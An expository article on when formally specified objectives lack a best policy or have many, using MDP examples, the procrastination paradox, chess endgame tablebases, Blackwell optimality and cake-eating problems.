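# When a formally specified objective has no maximizer or too many

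## What does it take for an objective to have a best policy?

In economics, operations research, decision theory and the study of artificial agents, people often express a goal as an objective, a rule that assigns a number to each way of behaving, or policy, with higher numbers for better policies. An agent pursuing the goal is then supposed to choose the policy with the highest number. This assumes that exactly one policy has the highest number. Sometimes none does, because for every policy there is another with a higher number, and sometimes many policies tie for the highest number but lead to quite different behavior. Whether a best policy exists, and whether it is unique, depends on the objective and the set of available policies. For one large and widely used class of problems, a short proof shows that at least one best policy exists.

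### An example with two states

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities of moving between states under each action, and a numerical reward that the agent collects at every step. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history of states and actions.

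A workshop has one machine, which is either old or new. At each step while the machine is old, the owner can keep it and earn 1, or replace it and earn 0 for that step. The new machine earns 2 at every step from then on, and the owner has no more decisions to make. Since the sum of these endless rewards is infinite, the usual objective multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for each step of delay. The value of a policy is the expected total of these discounted rewards.

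Let γ be 0.9. A new machine is then worth 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 20. Replacing the old machine at once is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, and keeping it forever is worth 10. Keeping it for n steps and then replacing it is worth 10 + 8 × 0.9ⁿ, so the value falls to 17.2 with one step of delay and to 16.48 with two. The value of a policy that picks the date at random is an average of these values, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The supremum (least upper bound) of the values is therefore 18. A policy whose value equals the supremum is a maximizer, or optimal policy, and the set of all maximizers is the argmax set. Here the argmax set has one member, if we ignore what a policy prescribes for histories that cannot occur under it.

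For a general discount factor, keeping the machine for n steps and then replacing it has the value

(1 + (2γ − 1)γⁿ) / (1 − γ).

The best policy depends on the sign of 2γ − 1. The owner should replace the machine at once if γ is above one half, and never if it is below. If γ is exactly one half, the machine and its earnings are the same as before, but the term with n disappears and every policy has the value 2, so the argmax set contains every policy.

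### When a supremum is a maximum

The general tool is the extreme value theorem, by which an upper semicontinuous function on a nonempty compact set attains its supremum. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) use this version for policies. A set is compact, in the sense needed here, if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. A function is upper semicontinuous if its value at a limit is never below what the approaching values tend to, though it may be higher.

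The proof starts with a sequence of options whose values approach the supremum. By compactness, some subsequence converges to an option in the set. By upper semicontinuity, that option's value is at least the supremum. No option's value can exceed the supremum, so this option attains it.

Without compactness, an objective may have no maximizer. For example, the function f(x) = x on the numbers from 0 up to but excluding 1 has the supremum 1 but never reaches it. The workshop likewise has no best policy if γ is 0.25 and a contract requires the owner to replace the machine eventually. Each further step of delay raises the value toward 4/3, but only never replacing the machine reaches 4/3, and the contract forbids that.

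Now let the set include 1 and define f(1) = 0. The set is compact, but the function drops at the point where it would otherwise reach its maximum. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a similar example for policies. An agent receives an undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t at the first step t at which it takes a certain action. Waiting one step longer always increases the reward, but waiting forever gives no reward.

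An objective can also lack a maximizer because its supremum is infinite. The function f(x) = 1/x for x between 0 and 1, with f(0) = 0, grows without bound as x approaches 0. This is another failure of semicontinuity, because an upper semicontinuous function with finite values on a compact set is always bounded above. If we set f(0) to infinity instead, the theorem guarantees a maximizer, but a maximizer of infinite value may be of little use. Without discounting, keeping the old machine and replacing it both earn an infinite total, so they count as equally good even though the new machine earns twice as much per step.

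### Why discounted problems with finite choices have a best policy

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, prove that an optimal policy exists in a setting wider than MDPs, where the environment may respond to the whole history. They assume finitely many actions and observations, rewards between 0 and 1, and weights on future rewards that have a finite sum. The weights need not be geometric (powers of a single γ). The proof shows that value is continuous and the set of policies is compact, then applies the extreme value theorem.

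Continuity follows from a bound that has a short proof in Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). If two policies agree for the first k steps, they collect the same expected rewards over those steps. After that, they differ most if one collects 1 at every step and the other collects 0. So if values are scaled to make the discount weights add up to 1, their values differ by at most the share of weight left after step k, which is γᵏ for geometric discounting.

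In the workshop, the policies of keeping the machine forever and replacing it after n steps agree for the first n steps. At γ = 0.9, their values differ by 8 × 0.9ⁿ. Rewards range from 0 to 2 and the weights add up to 10, so this difference is well within the bound of 20 × 0.9ⁿ. Leike (2016) defines an "effective horizon" in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* as the number of steps after which no more than a chosen share of the weight remains. For a share of 1 percent, it is 44 steps at γ = 0.9 and 459 steps at γ = 0.99.

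This suggests a distance between policies. Lattimore and Hutter define it as e^(−T), where T is the first step at which the two policies prescribe different actions after some history. Policies that agree for a long time are close, and the bound makes their values close too, so value is a continuous function of the policy.

The space of policies is compact because there are only finitely many deterministic ways to act over any fixed number of steps. With two actions and two observations, for example, a policy has to respond to 1 history at the first step, 4 at the second and 16 at the third. That makes 21 histories and 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, deterministic ways to act over three steps. Any infinite sequence of policies therefore contains infinitely many that agree at the first step. Among those, infinitely many agree through the second step, and so on. Taking one policy from each of these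 shrinking groups, in order, gives a subsequence whose members agree for more and more steps. The actions they settle on define a policy, which is the limit of the subsequence. The extreme value theorem now gives a maximizer.

Each of these assumptions matters. If the agent can name any positive whole number n and receives 1 − 1/n, it has infinitely many actions and no best one, even in a single-step problem. Lattimore and Hutter note that without finite sets of actions and observations, one would have to settle for policies that come within a small margin of the supremum. If the weights have no finite sum, Lattimore and Hutter instead require the expected future value to shrink to zero over time. Without that requirement, they write, even nearly optimal policies may not exist.

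The argument so far covers deterministic policies, and Grand-Clément extends it to randomized ones in finite MDPs. The value collected over the first n steps is a continuous function of finitely many probabilities, and the discounted remainder is uniformly small for large n. His notes also show why the theorem is useful for semicontinuous functions. If the transition probabilities are uncertain and a policy is scored by its worst case over a set of possibilities, the score is a pointwise infimum of continuous functions. Such an infimum is always upper semicontinuous, so a best policy still exists.

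In an ordinary finite MDP, let V(s) be the optimal value from state s. V satisfies the Bellman equation, in which V(s) is the largest, over all actions, of the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected V of the next state. Applying the right-hand side to any two candidate solutions multiplies the distance between them by at most γ. Because γ is below 1, only one solution exists. A policy that picks a maximizing action in each state is optimal from every starting state, and it needs neither randomness nor memory. For the workshop at γ = 0.9, V(new) solves V = 2 + 0.9V and equals 20. V(old) is the larger of 1 + 0.9 × V(old) and 0.9 × 20. It equals 18, since keeping the machine one more step would give only 17.2. *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) contains a mechanized proof that every finite MDP with a discount factor below 1 has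 an optimal policy. When the states form a continuum, the chosen actions must also be regular enough for expected values to be defined. Light (2026) explains this complication in *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming*.

Finiteness alone does not make value continuous in the policy. Suppose an agent can either wait and collect nothing or leave and collect 1, with no discounting, and it leaves with probability p at each step. Its value is 1 for every positive p and 0 when p is 0. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) locates such jumps at the boundary of the policy set, where some action has probability zero. Every positive p is still optimal in this example, but continuity no longer guarantees that a maximizer exists. For agents that act only on their current sensor reading, *Geometry of Policy Improvement* (2017) shows that discounted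 reward is always continuous in the policy, while long-run average reward requires a further assumption, without which an optimal policy may not exist.

Discounting is one of several ways to get continuity. Wyeth and Hutter replace rewards with a utility function that assigns a value to each whole history, including infinite ones. They show that an optimal policy exists if this function is continuous, meaning that a long enough initial part of any history determines the utility of the whole history to any desired precision. An objective that depends on what happens "eventually", with no deadline, can easily violate this condition.

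### One optimal value, possibly many optimal policies

A set of numbers has at most one least upper bound, so the optimal value is a single number, but more than one policy can reach it. The extreme value theorem guarantees at least one maximizer and doesn't limit how many there are. Grand-Clément therefore advises against speaking of "the" optimal policy.

Ties are one reason an objective can have several optimal policies. Two or more actions or policies tie when they have exactly the same value under the objective, as all the replacement dates do at γ = 0.5. If two actions tie for best at a state the agent visits repeatedly, it can always take the same one, alternate between them or toss a coin each time, and each of these patterns is optimal.

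An objective can also have several best policies because what a policy would do in states the agent never reaches has no effect on its value. In an example from Grand-Clément, two policies are optimal but an even mixture of them is not. From the start, action 1 leads to a left room and action 2 to a right room. In the left room only action 1 leads to a prize, and in the right room only action 2 does. Always taking action 1 wins the prize, and so does always taking action 2. A policy that tosses a fair coin between the two actions in every room wins only half the time, because it can enter either room and each original policy would choose the wrong action in the room it never enters.

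In the extreme case, the argmax set contains every policy. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes expected reward under a prior over all computable environments. For an agent with a finite lifetime, they construct a prior under which its actions make no difference to what it expects to observe, so all policies are optimal. What the agent does then depends entirely on its tie-breaking rule, which picks one member of the argmax set. They call the way one breaks a tie "irrelevant". By definition it doesn't affect the value, but it can affect things that the reward leaves out. For example, at γ = 0.5 one optimal owner scraps the old machine on the first day and another runs it forever.

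When no maximizer exists, a policy can still meet the weaker standard of epsilon-optimality, which requires its value to be within a chosen positive number ε (epsilon) of the supremum. If the supremum is finite, such policies exist for every positive ε, because otherwise a smaller number would be an upper bound. The owner whose contract requires a replacement at some date has no best date, but at γ = 0.25 waiting four steps comes within 0.003 of 4/3. Every later date does too, so infinitely many policies meet the standard, and it doesn't determine which one to use.

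Anyone who writes down an objective therefore has to specify what the agent should do instead of maximizing if no policy reaches the supremum, and who or what decides which policy it follows if many do.

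## How can every step be optimal and the whole plan fail?

In a finite MDP with discounting, an agent that picks a maximizing action in each state follows an optimal policy, but without discounting, the same method can produce the worst policy available.

### A button that pays more for waiting

Suppose an agent can press a button once. Pressing it at step t gives a reward of 1 − 2^(−t), which is 0.5 at step 1, 0.75 at step 2 and 0.875 at step 3. Never pressing it gives a reward of 0. The reward is not discounted.

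As long as the agent hasn't pressed the button, it can get a reward as close to 1 as it likes by waiting long enough before pressing. The optimal value is therefore 1 at every step. At step 3, pressing gives a reward of 0.875, while waiting gives no immediate reward but leads to step 4, where the optimal value is still 1. Waiting is better by 0.125. At step t it is better by 2^(−t), which is always positive. An agent that takes the better action at every step therefore waits forever and gets 0, which is less than it would get by pressing at any time.

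Each of these comparisons is correct. Waiting is correctly valued at 1 on the assumption that the agent will press at some later step, but at every later step the same comparison favors waiting again.

Choosing the moment at random doesn't produce a best policy either. If the agent presses with probability p at each step, its expected payoff is 1/(1 + p) for any p above 0. The payoff rises as p shrinks, from 0.909 at p = 0.1 to 0.990 at p = 0.01, but at p = 0 the agent never presses and the payoff drops to 0, so the value is not upper semicontinuous there.

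The Bellman equation doesn't reveal the problem. Here it requires V(t) to be the larger of 1 − 2^(−t) and V(t + 1). The constant 1 is a solution, but so is the constant 5. Waiting carries no penalty, so if V(t + 1) is 5, V(t) is too. In *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction*, Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009) study a similar equation without discounting, for problems such as getting an aircraft to its destination before it collides with anything. They identify the optimal value as the smallest nonnegative solution in the class they consider. For the button, the smallest nonnegative solution is 1.

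### Thrifty and equalizing policies

In their book on gambling problems, *How to Gamble If You Must*, Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage separated the two things that can go wrong with a plan. *On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies* (Sudderth, 1972) carried their result over to standard probability theory. The lecture notes *Thirfty and equalizing policies* (2023) give a short proof for problems with nonnegative rewards.

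The proof tracks the sum of the rewards the agent has collected so far and the optimal value of its current state, which is the most it can still expect to get. At the start the agent has collected nothing, so the sum equals the optimal value V*. After each action, the expected sum stays the same or falls, because no action does better on average than the best available. It therefore approaches a limit, Λ. This limit is at least as large as the policy's actual value V, because it includes everything the agent collects plus whatever still seems attainable in the long run.

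A policy is thrifty if Λ = V*, which means that none of its actions lowers the best value still attainable. It is equalizing if V = Λ, which means that the expected amount still attainable shrinks to zero, so the agent eventually collects what the optimal value promised. A policy's total shortfall is

V* − V = (V* − Λ) + (Λ − V).

Neither bracket can be negative, so the shortfall is zero exactly when both brackets are zero. A policy is therefore optimal exactly when it is both thrifty and equalizing. Karatzas and Sudderth (2010), in *Two Characterizations of Optimality in Dynamic Programming*, write that this holds "in great generality".

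For the button, V* is 1, and the shortfall divides as follows.

| Policy | Value | Lost through actions (V* − Λ) | Never collected (Λ − V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press at step 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Press at step 10 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Toss a coin once, then press at step 1 or never | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Never press | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Waiting forever is thrifty but not equalizing. Pressing at a fixed step is equalizing, but it gives up the chance of a slightly larger payoff, so it isn't thrifty.

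The theorem also gives another proof that the button problem has no optimal policy. The lecture notes show that a policy is thrifty exactly when, with probability one, every action it takes conserves the optimal value. In the button problem, only waiting does that, so a thrifty policy waits at every step and never collects anything.

With a discount factor below 1 and bounded rewards, the discounted reward still attainable shrinks to zero over time under every policy. Every policy is therefore equalizing, so an agent only has to be thrifty to be optimal, which it can do by choosing an optimal action in each state.

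### A prize that is always available

The step-by-step method can fail even when best policies exist, unlike in the button problem, which has none. In the earlier example, an agent can either wait without penalty or leave with a prize of 1. A policy's value is the probability that the agent ever takes the prize, so taking it at step 1 and taking it at step 1,000 are both optimal.

While the prize is still there, the optimal value is 1. Taking it gives a reward of 1 and leaves nothing to collect, while waiting gives a reward of 0 and leaves the optimal value at 1. Both actions therefore conserve the optimal value at every step, so every policy is thrifty. The policies differ only in whether they are equalizing.

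The outcome therefore depends on the tie-breaking rule. If a program breaks ties by taking the first tied action on its list, and "wait" comes first, it waits forever and gets 0. Taking the prize with the same positive probability at every step avoids this, but a probability that shrinks too fast does not. If the probability of taking the prize is 1/4 at step 1, 1/9 at step 2, 1/16 at step 3 and so on, the agent has a one-half chance of never taking it, so the policy is worth only 0.5.

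A value function gives the highest total reward the agent can still get from each state. An optimal policy never takes an action that lowers this total, so the agent can use the value function to rule out such actions. But several actions may remain, and the agent can't tell from the value function whether repeating one of them will ever lead to the reward. It could find out by calculating the value of each complete policy, which is 0 for waiting forever and 1 for taking the prize at once.

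Chatterjee and colleagues prove that a policy that picks a maximizing action in every state is optimal for their problem. But they assume that under every policy the process reaches the target or leaves the safe region in finite time, which is false if the agent can wait forever.

### Making progress in a won chess endgame

Programmers of chess engines have met this problem in practice. They have computed the result of perfect play for positions with only a few pieces and stored it in endgame tablebases. Ronald de Man's Syzygy tablebases have two files for each combination of pieces. According to de Man's documentation in *thebigfuzzy/tb*, one file stores whether a position is a win, a draw or a loss (WDL), and the other stores the "distance to zero" (DTZ), the number of moves to the next capture or pawn move. Those moves reset to zero the count for the fifty-move rule, under which a player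 can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

The WDL file is in effect a value function with three values. In a won position, every move that keeps the win has the same value. In a forum post in *How texel probes endgame tablebases*, de Man, writing as syzygy, gives the example of a king, rook and two pawns against a king and rook. Almost every move wins there, including rook moves that make no progress. De Man writes that knowing two positions are both wins therefore doesn't help an engine find mate.

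An engine that chose carelessly among the tied moves could move its rook back and forth, with a won position every time, until the game was drawn by repetition or the fifty-move rule. Unlike the agent with the prize, it can't delay forever, and one of its last rook moves is a mistake that throws away the win. But a WDL entry doesn't reflect how often a position has occurred or how many of the fifty moves the players have used, so it doesn't identify that mistake.

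The distance measure breaks the tie in favor of moves that make progress. If an engine plays only winning moves that reduce the distance, it must eventually reach a capture or a pawn move, and a game has only finitely many of those. An ending with seven pieces, for example, allows at most five captures, and no pawn can move more than six times. *Syzygy endgame tablebase probing*, in the python-chess documentation, says that play based on a version of DTZ guarantees the win in a won position because it makes progress while "keeping the win in hand", though this isn't always the most straightforward way to win.

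*7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, an announcement by revoof on the chess site Lichess, reports a position in which Black can delay White's winning capture for 1,034 half-moves, or 517 moves by each side. Without the fifty-move rule, White is winning throughout. The announcement describes the DTZ files as optional, but "required to reliably convert complicated endings".

An engine can often win without DTZ files because it also searches ahead. When bob asked in *syzygy question* whether WDL tables still had a problem with progress, de Man confirmed that engines should use WDL during the search and DTZ for the position on the board. De Man added that an engine without DTZ files could use WDL to discard the moves that spoil the result and then search the rest, but that this would not work in all positions.

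Even with DTZ files, the engine Stockfish doesn't normally play the move with the shortest distance, because de Man says always doing so would look ugly. A change he made in April 2018, recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20180418-1646* (2018), normally ranks all winning moves equally and lets the search choose among them. Once a position has occurred twice, the engine ranks moves strictly by DTZ so that it can't repeat the position again and draw.

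### Agents that trust their successors

An agent can also decide to wait because of what it expects later agents to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky described this "procrastination paradox" in 2013. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) presents it for an agent that can rewrite its own code and so has to predict how its future versions will behave. The agent wants a button to be pressed and doesn't care when. If it does nothing, it will be in the same situation at the next step. As with the prize, delaying loses nothing and pressing at once is optimal.

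In this model, the agent presses a button by default and takes another action only if it finds a proof that the action is at least as good. Pressing has utility 1. The utility of waiting depends on what the agent's successor does, and the successor is the same program one step later. The agent reasons that its successor will either press or have a proof that waiting is at least as good as pressing. If the successor presses, the utility is 1. If it has such a proof, and everything it can prove is true, the utility is also 1. Waiting now is therefore as good as pressing now, so the agent waits. Every successor can use the same argument, so none of them ever presses the button.

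The argument fails because the agent assumes that whatever its successor can prove is true, even though the successor uses the same axioms. Since 0 = 1 is false, this assumption implies that the axioms cannot prove it, and so that they are consistent. The agent's theory would then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this kind can do that only if it is inconsistent, in which case it proves every statement, including that waiting is harmless.

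If the agent reasons with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, it can't make this assumption. It finds no proof in favor of waiting, so it presses. But it also can't justify obviously safe changes to its own code if the new version would rely on proofs in the same theory. This problem is called the "Löbian obstacle", after a theorem by Martin Löb. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a good way around the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

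An agent could be free of contradictions and still wrongly believe that someone will press the button. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff constructed an endless sequence of theories, each of which proves that the next is sound, meaning that the next proves only true statements. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, notes that these theories are consistent but unsound, so they prove some false statements.

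Fallenstein and Soares discuss two partial solutions. The first is to give each successor a weaker theory than its predecessor's. An agent that starts seven levels above ZFC can trust its successors seven times, after which the argument for waiting no longer works. The second is to use an endless sequence of sound theories in which each trusts the next only about certain statements, such as claims that something holds at every time. "The AI does not destroy the world up to time t", for every t, has the right form, but "Someone presses the button at some time" does not. They show that a comparison of discounted rewards can also take the right form.

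The paradox also arises without formal proofs. The discussion *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* recreates it with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Each step has its own agent. Let bᵢ be the probability, according to the oracle, that agent i or a later agent presses the button. Agent i must press if bᵢ₊₁ is below 1, and may do anything if it equals 1.

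Suppose some bᵢ were below 1. Then bᵢ₊₁ would be below 1 too, because a press by a later agent also counts toward bᵢ. Agent i would therefore have to press, which would make bᵢ equal to 1, a contradiction. So every bᵢ equals 1, and no agent has to press. If none does, the oracle's answers remain consistent, since each bᵢ equals 1 only because the next one does. In the same way, a promise of 5 satisfied the Bellman equation for the first button.

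One reply in the discussion is to require utility to be a continuous function of the agents' actions, so that sufficiently late actions make almost no difference. The discussion suggests that one could then probably prove that the agents act optimally, but gives no proof. Discounting shows why this might work. If the prize loses a tenth of its value at each step and everyone keeps waiting, waiting can't be worth half the current prize, because after seven steps the whole prize is worth less than that half.

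The same discussion raises a doubt about whether utility should be continuous. Continuity implies that, for some finite time t, a wonderful civilization that lasts until t and then dies out is almost as good as one that lasts forever. Someone who thinks extinction would be a great loss however late it came can't accept this, so their utility function can't be continuous. Requiring continuity would then remove the paradox only by changing what the agent cares about.

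Another participant argues that the error is a missing base case. Each agent shows that the button will be pressed if its successor's reasoning is right, but the chain never reaches an agent that presses it. The participant points out that the button does get pressed, with the same utility function, if the chain of successors has to end, either because the universe is finite or because the first agent builds in a limit. Fallenstein and Soares include such a limit in their descending theories, but find this solution unsatisfactory because the agent also runs out of justifications for useful changes to its code.

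## Does discounting or averaging guarantee a best policy?

Discounting solves the button problem if rewards are bounded, but it doesn't help if later rewards grow as fast as the discount shrinks them.

### Rewards that outgrow the discount

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and an agent that stops after t steps gets a single reward of (1 − 2^(−t)) / 0.9ᵗ. The reward is 0.56 after one step, 2.9 after ten and 194 after fifty. Discounting multiplies it by 0.9ᵗ, which leaves a present value of 1 − 2^(−t). This is the same payoff as the undiscounted button's, so again no policy is best.

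Unbounded rewards don't always cause this failure. Here the reward eventually grows by about 11 percent a step, which exactly offsets the discount. If the reward for stopping after t steps is simply t, it is also unbounded, but its present value, t × 0.9ᵗ, rises to 3.49 and then falls toward zero. Stopping after nine steps and stopping after ten both give exactly this maximum value, so there are two best stopping times.

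*A Counterexample in Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Hordijk and Tijms, 1972) gives an example of the same kind with states 1, 2, 3 and so on. In state i, the controller can either move to state i + 1 and receive nothing, or collect (1 − 1/i) / αⁱ and stop, where α is the discount factor. From state i, collecting after t steps has the present value (1 − 1/(i + t)) / αⁱ, which rises toward 1/αⁱ as t grows but never reaches it. Randomizing doesn't reach it either, because it averages values that are all below 1/αⁱ.

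An earlier counterexample by Derman ruled out only an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same state. Hordijk and Tijms point out that a randomized policy was still optimal in that example, because its expected reward was infinite. In their example, every value is finite and no policy of any kind is optimal. This can't happen in a finite MDP, because its rewards take only finitely many values.

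### Average reward and overtaking

Some objectives have no natural discount factor. For example, if the rewards are the welfare of successive generations, discounting gives later generations less weight. The most common alternative is the long-run average, which is the total reward over the first T steps divided by T, as T grows.

This average may not converge. Suppose an agent chooses between rewards of 1 and 0, and switches after 1 step, then after 2 more, then 4, then 8, and so on. Its average keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds. One can score such a policy by the upper or the lower limit of its averages. *Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) shows that in finite MDPs, the same stationary deterministic policy is optimal under both definitions.

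Averaging guarantees a best policy in a finite MDP, but many policies are often tied for best. In the workshop, the old machine earns 1 a step, and a new one earns 2 a step after one step with no earnings. Replacing the machine tomorrow and replacing it in a thousand years both give a long-run average of 2, because earnings over a finite number of steps don't affect that average.

The overtaking criterion compares running totals instead. A policy is overtaking optimal if, against every other policy, its total eventually stays level or ahead, apart from a shortfall that shrinks to zero. The owner who replaces the machine at once has earned 2T − 2 after T steps. An owner who first keeps it for n steps has earned 2T − 2 − n once the new machine is running, and stays n behind forever. Replacing at once is therefore the only overtaking optimal choice.

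In other problems, the policy with the higher total reward keeps changing. *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2017) gives an example in which an agent chooses once between two streams of rewards. Stream A is 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. Stream B starts with a reward of c and continues 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. If c is 0.5, A's total is 1.5 higher than B's after every odd step and 0.5 lower after every even step. Neither stream overtakes the other, so no policy is overtaking optimal. Some economists use a weaker definition that calls a policy optimal if no other policy overtakes it. Under that definition, both streams are optimal.

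Averaging the lead over time gives a criterion called average overtaking. In this example, A's average lead is 1 − c, so A is better if c is below 1 and B is better if c is above 1. The long-run average reward is 1 for both streams, whatever the value of c.

Jonsson proves that, for a large family of criteria, any policy that is best among stationary policies is also best among them under average overtaking. The family consists of rankings of reward streams that meet five conditions. An improvement at any single step makes a stream better, and swapping the rewards of two steps makes no difference. If one stream is better than another whenever both are cut off at a late enough step, it is at least as good when neither is cut off. The ranking of two streams doesn't change if both start one step later after the same first reward, or if the same stream is added to both.

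### Optimal for every discount factor close to 1

David Blackwell defined a criterion that uses discounting but doesn't depend on a particular discount factor. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. Replacing the workshop's machine at once is Blackwell optimal because it is optimal for every γ from one half up to 1.

For the two streams, the discounted value of A minus that of B is 2/(1 + γ) − c. As γ approaches 1, the first term falls toward 1 but stays above it. The criteria therefore give these results:

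| c | Average reward | Overtaking | Average overtaking | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | tie | no best policy | A | A |
| 1 | tie | no best policy | tie | A |
| 1.5 | tie | no best policy | B | B |
| 3 | tie | B | B | B |

Blackwell proved that every finite MDP has a stationary deterministic policy that is Blackwell optimal. The proof relies on there being only finitely many such policies. With ten states and two actions in each, for example, there are 1,024. For any discount factor γ, at least one of these policies is optimal from every state. The value of each policy from a given state solves a finite set of linear equations involving γ, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such ratios are equal either everywhere or at only finitely many points.

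The ranking of any two policies therefore changes only finitely many times as γ rises toward 1. Since there are finitely many policies and states, all the rankings stop changing at some point below 1. A policy that is optimal for one discount factor between that point and 1 is optimal for every discount factor in that range.

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) uses such a threshold, the "Blackwell discount factor", to find Blackwell optimal policies by solving an ordinary discounted problem. The threshold can be very close to 1. As the discount factor rises, stream B overtakes stream A at 0.905 if c is 1.05 and at 0.998 if c is 1.001.

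In a finite MDP, a Blackwell optimal policy also has the highest long-run average reward, so requiring Blackwell optimality narrows the set of policies that tie on average reward. In the workshop, only immediate replacement remains. Policies can still tie, but only if they have the same expected reward at every step. A policy's value is a power series in γ whose coefficients are its expected rewards at each step, so two policies with equal values for every γ near 1 must have equal coefficients.

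### Infinitely many states

Blackwell's theorem can fail when there are infinitely many states, even if rewards are bounded. *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation*, by Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, gives an example with two hidden states, one good and one bad. The agent starts in the bad state and never observes its state or its rewards. It can push, which earns nothing but moves it from the bad state to the good one with probability one half, or collect, which earns 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one. Once in the good state, the agent stays there.

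After n pushes, the agent is in the good state with probability 1 − 2^(−n). The agent needs to know only how many times it has pushed, so the problem is equivalent to an MDP with observable states 0, 1, 2 and so on, where collecting in state n earns 1 − 2^(−n).

For each discount factor γ there is a best policy, which is to push a certain number of times and then collect forever. The best number of pushes is 3 at γ = 0.9, 6 at γ = 0.99 and 9 at γ = 0.999. It grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so no policy of this form is Blackwell optimal. Pushing forever earns nothing, and if a policy ever collects and then pushes, swapping those two actions improves it for γ close enough to 1. So no deterministic policy is Blackwell optimal, and Rosenberg and colleagues show that randomizing doesn't help.

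Average reward does have a maximizer here. If the agent pushes at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on and collects at all others, it becomes almost certain to be in the good state, and the fraction of steps it spends pushing goes to zero. Its long-run average is 1, which no policy can exceed. But if the agent had to keep collecting once it started, no policy would maximize average reward either. Collecting from state n onward would give an average of 1 − 2^(−n), so one more push would always be better.

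Rosenberg and colleagues describe an example by Lehrer and Sorin in which no policy is even approximately Blackwell optimal. The example has countably many states and deterministic moves. The best discounted value per step and the best average over n steps both converge, but to different numbers, so no single policy can stay close to the optimum for all long horizons and for all discount factors near 1.

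### Plans that recede with the horizon

Economists call a similar failure the cake-eating problem, which goes back to David Gale. Someone has one cake to eat over infinitely many days and doesn't discount. Eating an amount x on one day gives utility x/(1 + x), so each further bite on the same day adds less. Eating the whole cake on the first day gives 0.5. Spreading it evenly over ten days gives 0.909, and over a hundred days 0.990. Since x/(1 + x) is less than x for any positive x, every plan gives less than 1.

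No plan is overtaking optimal either. If a plan assigns different amounts to two days, eating the average of the two amounts on both days increases the running total from the later day on. An optimal plan would therefore have to assign the same amount to every day. With one cake and infinitely many days, that amount must be zero, and eating nothing is the worst plan.

*Optimal Population in a Finite Horizon* (2016) obtains the same result for generations that share a stock of capital and have logarithmic utility. Without discounting, the best plan for a finite number of generations gives the first one a share that approaches zero as the number grows, and in the limit the generations "must all be equally non-existent".

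The difficulty also affects growth models in which capital is productive. *Non-Existence of Optimal Programs in Continuous Time* (2016) notes that economists have known since Gale's work in 1967 that such models don't always have an overtaking optimal plan. In 1970 Brock proved that, under a further condition, there is a plan that no other plan overtakes. Both of Jonsson's streams were optimal in this weaker sense.

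Marcus Hutter gives a version for artificial agents in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". An agent gets a reward of 1 on each day of holiday and nothing on working days, and s consecutive days of work entitle it to s² days of holiday. If it lives for 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 days and then rest for 100. The longer it lives, the longer it should work first, so with a lifetime of 10,100 days it should work for the first 100. If its lifetime has no limit and it does whatever is best for all sufficiently long lifetimes, it works every day, always postponing its holiday, and its total reward is 0.

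A discount factor below 1 would make this agent take holidays, but Hutter objects that any such factor introduces an arbitrary time scale of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Average reward would also have a maximizer here. The agent could work 1 day and rest 1, work 2 and rest 4, work 3 and rest 9, and so on. After a hundred rounds it would have spent 98.5 percent of its days on holiday, and this share tends to 100 percent. Hutter objects to averaging because an agent could behave arbitrarily for the first k steps without lowering its score.

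### Weighting time in an unusual way

Discounting and averaging are two of many ways to weight payoffs by time. Neyman (2023), in *Additive valuations of streams of payoffs*, studies weightings that obey what he calls the time value of money principle. Under this principle, one stream is at least as good as another if its running total is never lower. Discounting obeys the principle, and so does averaging over the first n steps.

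Neyman calls a weighting patient if it gives each individual step zero weight, so that only the distant future counts. For patient weightings, the principle holds exactly when the value of every stream lies between the lower and upper limits of its running averages. Under this condition, every finite MDP has an optimal policy, and any Blackwell optimal policy is optimal for all such weightings.

Without the condition, a finite MDP may have no optimal policy. Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations*, prove this with a three-state example in which moves are deterministic. At every odd step the agent is in state 1 and chooses either a reward of 1 now and 0 at the next step, or 0 now and 1 at the next step. States 2 and 3 give the second reward and lead back to state 1. Every policy earns exactly 1 in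 each pair of steps, so every policy has an average reward of one half.

The weighting assigns a number to every set of steps. The set of all steps has weight 1, each single step has weight 0, and if two sets share no steps, the weight of their union is the sum of their weights. Half of the weight measures how often something happens on odd steps. The other half falls entirely on the multiples of 2, but also entirely on the multiples of 4, of 8, and of every higher power of 2. An ordinary probability distribution can't do this, because no step is a multiple of every power of 2.

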